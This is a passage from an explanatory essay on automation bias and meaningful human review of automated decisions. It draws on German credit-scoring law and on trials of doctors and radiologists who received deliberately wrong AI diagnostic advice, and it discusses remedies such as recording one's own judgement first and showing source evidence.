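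Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applies the test from the CJEU's credit ruling to profiling in general, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

From 20 November 2026, a new German law will create an exception to Article 22 for scoring but limit what may go into a score. Its text appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). Agencies may not use a person's name, age, sex, address, social media data or bank payments, or sensitive data such as health records. The law therefore requires input minimisation, which can exclude useful information, such as payments into a bank account that might show that someone who has never borrowed money has a steady income.

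People will be able to ask which data and criteria an agency used, which criteria counted most and who received the score. Reuters points out that they won't first have to show that the score harmed them. They can also contest a decision based on the score and have a human make it. But like the EU's rule on complaints about account suspensions, the section on scoring sets no minimum time for that person's review.

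### Doctors who received wrong advice

Experiments in medicine show how often people follow a model when it is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial of doctors who used ChatGPT-4o to help with diagnosis. According to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, participants had to be registered in Pakistan and have at least ten hours of training in using a language model, including hands-on practice.

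*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review), describes a trial that compared doctors who received recommendations containing errors with doctors who received error-free ones. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower. It reports a gap of 18.3 points when the researchers counted only each doctor's first-choice diagnosis.

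AI-Rx calls the 14 points a reduction "from AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. If unaided doctors would have scored 80%, for example, about five of the 14 points would come from correct advice helping the control group, and the other nine from the harm done by the errors.

The newsletter also concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem". The trial can't show this, because every doctor in it had been trained. Ten hours of training didn't remove the effect, but untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also introduced the errors on purpose, so its results don't show how often ChatGPT gives bad medical advice.

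The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the effect on radiologists. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
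|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, although they could see the mammogram themselves. Some of those mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway. After the first ten mammograms, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a system that rarely errs.

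People resist wrong advice more often in some settings. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, describes a study of software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in only a quarter of cases, but unnecessary drug treatment still followed in 10%.

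### Advice that helps on balance

A model that sometimes misleads doctors may still improve their work overall. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI, while correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten". That figure probably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold. If so, a doctor who is right half the time alone would be right about 91% of the time with correct advice.

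Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong:

advice helps if e < g / (g + l)

Here e is the model's error rate, g is how much correct advice raises the doctors' accuracy, and l is how much wrong advice lowers it. Suppose correct advice adds 10 points and wrong advice subtracts 30. The advice helps if the model is wrong less than a quarter of the time. At an error rate of 5%, the doctors gain 8 points on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30), but at 30% they lose 2. The rule treats all errors as equally serious, so a model could satisfy it and still cause more harm if its errors were the kind that kill patients.

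Doctors may also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American doctors access to a language model along with their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

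The doctors would therefore have done better on those cases if they had followed the model more often. This doesn't justify removing doctors from a hospital, because the model received written case descriptions in which somebody had already collected the relevant facts. In a clinic, a doctor has to collect them herself, and she may notice something that never reaches the model.

### What a real check requires

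A useful reviewer rejects the model's wrong recommendations and accepts the right ones. She needs enough time to tell them apart, and harder cases take longer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to verify. If a loan officer has two minutes for each application and a call to an employer takes fifteen, she will usually accept the score.

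She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a payslip and a list of the applicant's debts, because a sentence like "this applicant has a high risk of default" gives her nothing to check. The employee at Meta who acted on an agent's wrong advice could perhaps have tested it first, but someone who receives only a score can't do that.

Letting reviewers disagree with a model may have little effect if disagreeing is harder or riskier for them than agreeing. Suppose a bank lets its loan officers overrule a credit score, but only with a manager's signature. If an officer overrules the score and the borrower defaults, her manager asks her why. If she follows the score and turns away a reliable customer, nobody finds out. An officer who wants to keep her job will probably follow the score.

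If a bank doesn't want the score to be decisive, PayTechLaw advises it to document how much weight it gave the score, what else it considered, and perhaps how a person was involved. Such records are useful, but a form on which every officer ticks "income considered" doesn't show that anyone has ever approved a loan despite a poor score. The bank also has to record how often its officers overrule the model and whether they were right.

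Suppose a model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would have repaid their loans. If a loan officer overrules it five times, she corrects at most five of the 100 errors, and at least 95 still take effect. But overruling the model more often isn't necessarily better. If she overruled 100 refusals at random, she would correct only about ten errors, and the bank would lend to about 90 people who wouldn't repay.

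The bank can later see which of those borrowers repaid. It can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't count the errors its officers missed. It could estimate them by including some cases with deliberately wrong advice, as the medical researchers did. It would need to use invented applicants or correct the results before they affected anyone.

### When the reviewer sees only what the model saw

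Input minimisation can weaken this check. Suppose Jonas applies for a car loan, and an agency's file on him contains an unpaid debt that belongs to another man. The model gives him a low score, which is reasonable given that file. A loan officer who sees only that file will also find the score reasonable, however long she spends on it, because the file contains no sign of the mistake. She could find the mistake by asking Jonas about the debt or looking at his own records.

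In OQ's case, the lender probably had even less to go on than this officer, because it received a score without the calculation behind it. A bank that knows an applicant's income can at least compare the score with that. German consumer-credit law requires lenders to consider factors such as income and assets, though lawyers disagree about how strictly this applies to small loans.

The same thing can happen in medicine when a model receives only a summary of a patient's case. If the summary leaves out a drug the patient takes, the model may recommend a treatment that reacts badly with it. A doctor who reads only the summary has no reason to object, but one who checks the patient's medical record or talks to her can catch the mistake.

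The model and the reviewer should therefore sometimes receive different material. A hospital can keep the model's input short and still let the doctor open the full record, just as the town forum could let its reviewer open Dana's history. This lets a person see more of the patient's private information, but the doctor treating her would normally have access to it anyway.

### Judging first and showing the sources

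One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the model's. *Black Box Warning* quotes earlier research, prompted by problems with autopilots, which found that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other evidence. A doctor who has to write down her own diagnosis first must look at the evidence before she sees the model's diagnosis.

This order also produces a record of how the advice changed each diagnosis. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 cases, then sees the advice and changes 12 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 4 right ones to wrong. The advice has helped her on balance, and the hospital can study the 4 cases where it did harm. Without her first answers, the hospital would know only how many of her final diagnoses were correct.

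The method takes longer, and a doctor who knows that advice is coming may write down her first answer carelessly. She can also abandon a correct answer as soon as she sees that the model's answer is different. The mammogram study can't show how much judging first would help, because it didn't compare radiologists who judged before seeing the suggestion with those who judged afterwards.

Another remedy is to show the reviewer why the model gave its answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one.

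Unlike an explanation, source material lets the reviewer check the model's answer. If a model concludes that a patient's kidneys are failing, the hospital can show the doctor the blood test next to that conclusion. Doctors should then defer to the model less, if they defer partly because checking is hard. But if the model also selects which results to show, it may leave out one that contradicts its conclusion, so the doctor needs a way to open the rest.

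A hospital can also remind doctors that the model makes mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a ClinicalTrialsFinder registry entry for a trial that began in January 2026, describes a reminder that shows doctors how accurate the model usually is, along with a colour that indicates how confident they should be in its answer to the current case. The colour can draw doctors' attention to doubtful answers only if wrong answers tend to get low ratings. If a wrong diagnosis gets the colour for high confidence, a doctor may check it less carefully than she would have without any colour.
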